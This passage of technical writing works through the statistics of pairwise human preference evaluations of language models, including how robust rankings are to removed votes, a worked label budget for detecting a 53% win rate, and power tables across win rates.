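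Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully designed prompts. They also found that robustness depends on the gap in scores, so a wider gap between MT-Bench's top two models would have the same effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to lead by enough that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average.

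Even a well-planned test can lose significance when a few chosen votes are removed, so a developer should not reject a result for that reason alone. Suppose a test has 2,181 untied comparisons and the trained model wins 53% of them. Removing 41 of its wins, less than 2% of the labels, would make the result non-significant. Searching for such influential votes is more useful as a way to choose which ones to inspect, in case they come from one careless rater or a broken prompt.

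### A budget for a 53% win rate

Suppose a developer would replace its current model with one that has a 53% win rate against it, a gain of 21 Elo points, and wants 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A fifth of comparisons end in ties, each rater gives 50 labels on prompts that nobody else labels, and labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.02. The developer will test each of five candidate models against the current one.

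| Step | Calculation | Labels for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, independent comparisons | 7.849 / (4 × 0.03²) | about 2,180 |
| 20% ties | divide by 0.8 | about 2,725 |
| 50 labels per rater | multiply by 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 | about 5,400 |
| Five candidates, Bonferroni correction | multiply by 11.68 / 7.849 = 1.49 | about 8,000 |

The last step replaces the 5% significance level with 1%, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors. The 8,000 labels are for one candidate, so testing all five takes about 40,000. Using 500 labels on each candidate to choose the best, then testing only that one on 5,400 fresh comparisons, would take 7,900 labels.

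The same steps give very different totals for other win rates.

| True win rate | Untied, independent | With ties and shared raters | With five candidates, for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 12,100 | 18,100 |
| 53% | 2,181 | 5,400 | 8,000 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,940 | 2,900 |
| 60% | 197 | 490 | 720 |

Multiplying the factors gives only an approximate total, because ties and shared raters interact. A rater who gives 50 labels with 20% ties supplies only 40 untied ones. If the developer measured the correlation of 0.02 on untied labels, the factor for shared raters is 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78, and the total before the correction for five candidates falls from 5,400 to about 4,850.

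Shared prompts increase the design effect further, and their contribution is added to that of shared raters. Shared raters contribute 0.98. With three labels per prompt and a correlation of 0.46 between them, shared prompts contribute 2 × 0.46 = 0.92, so the combined design effect is 1 + 0.98 + 0.92 = 2.90. Multiplying the separate factors, 1.98 and 1.92, would give 3.80 and raise the requirement from about 7,900 labels to 10,400.

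The Bonferroni factor depends on both the number of candidates and the power, and falls to 1.42 at 90% power. It is also larger than necessary if the candidates' results are correlated.

The calculation also assumes that the developer adds raters and prompts along with labels. If each rater gives 50 labels, 5,400 labels require 108 raters. Forty raters could not supply enough however many labels each gave, because their labels would be equivalent to at most 40/0.02 = 2,000 independent ones. A fixed set of 800 prompts would also be too small, unless the developer cares only about those prompts. With a correlation of 0.46 between labels on the same prompt, the labels would be equivalent to at most 800/0.46, or about 1,740, independent ones.

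The budget needs no separate factor for annotator noise, because the 53% is a win rate in raters' choices and already reflects their mistakes. If 53% were instead the share of prompts on which the trained model's output is truly better, and random errors limited agreement between raters to 73%, the first line of the budget would rise from 2,180 to about 4,740.

Under these assumptions about ties and raters, an evaluation with 800 labels, about the size of Cohere's, would have roughly a 19% chance of detecting a 53% win rate, even with a single candidate. For an 80% chance, the true win rate would have to be about 58%.
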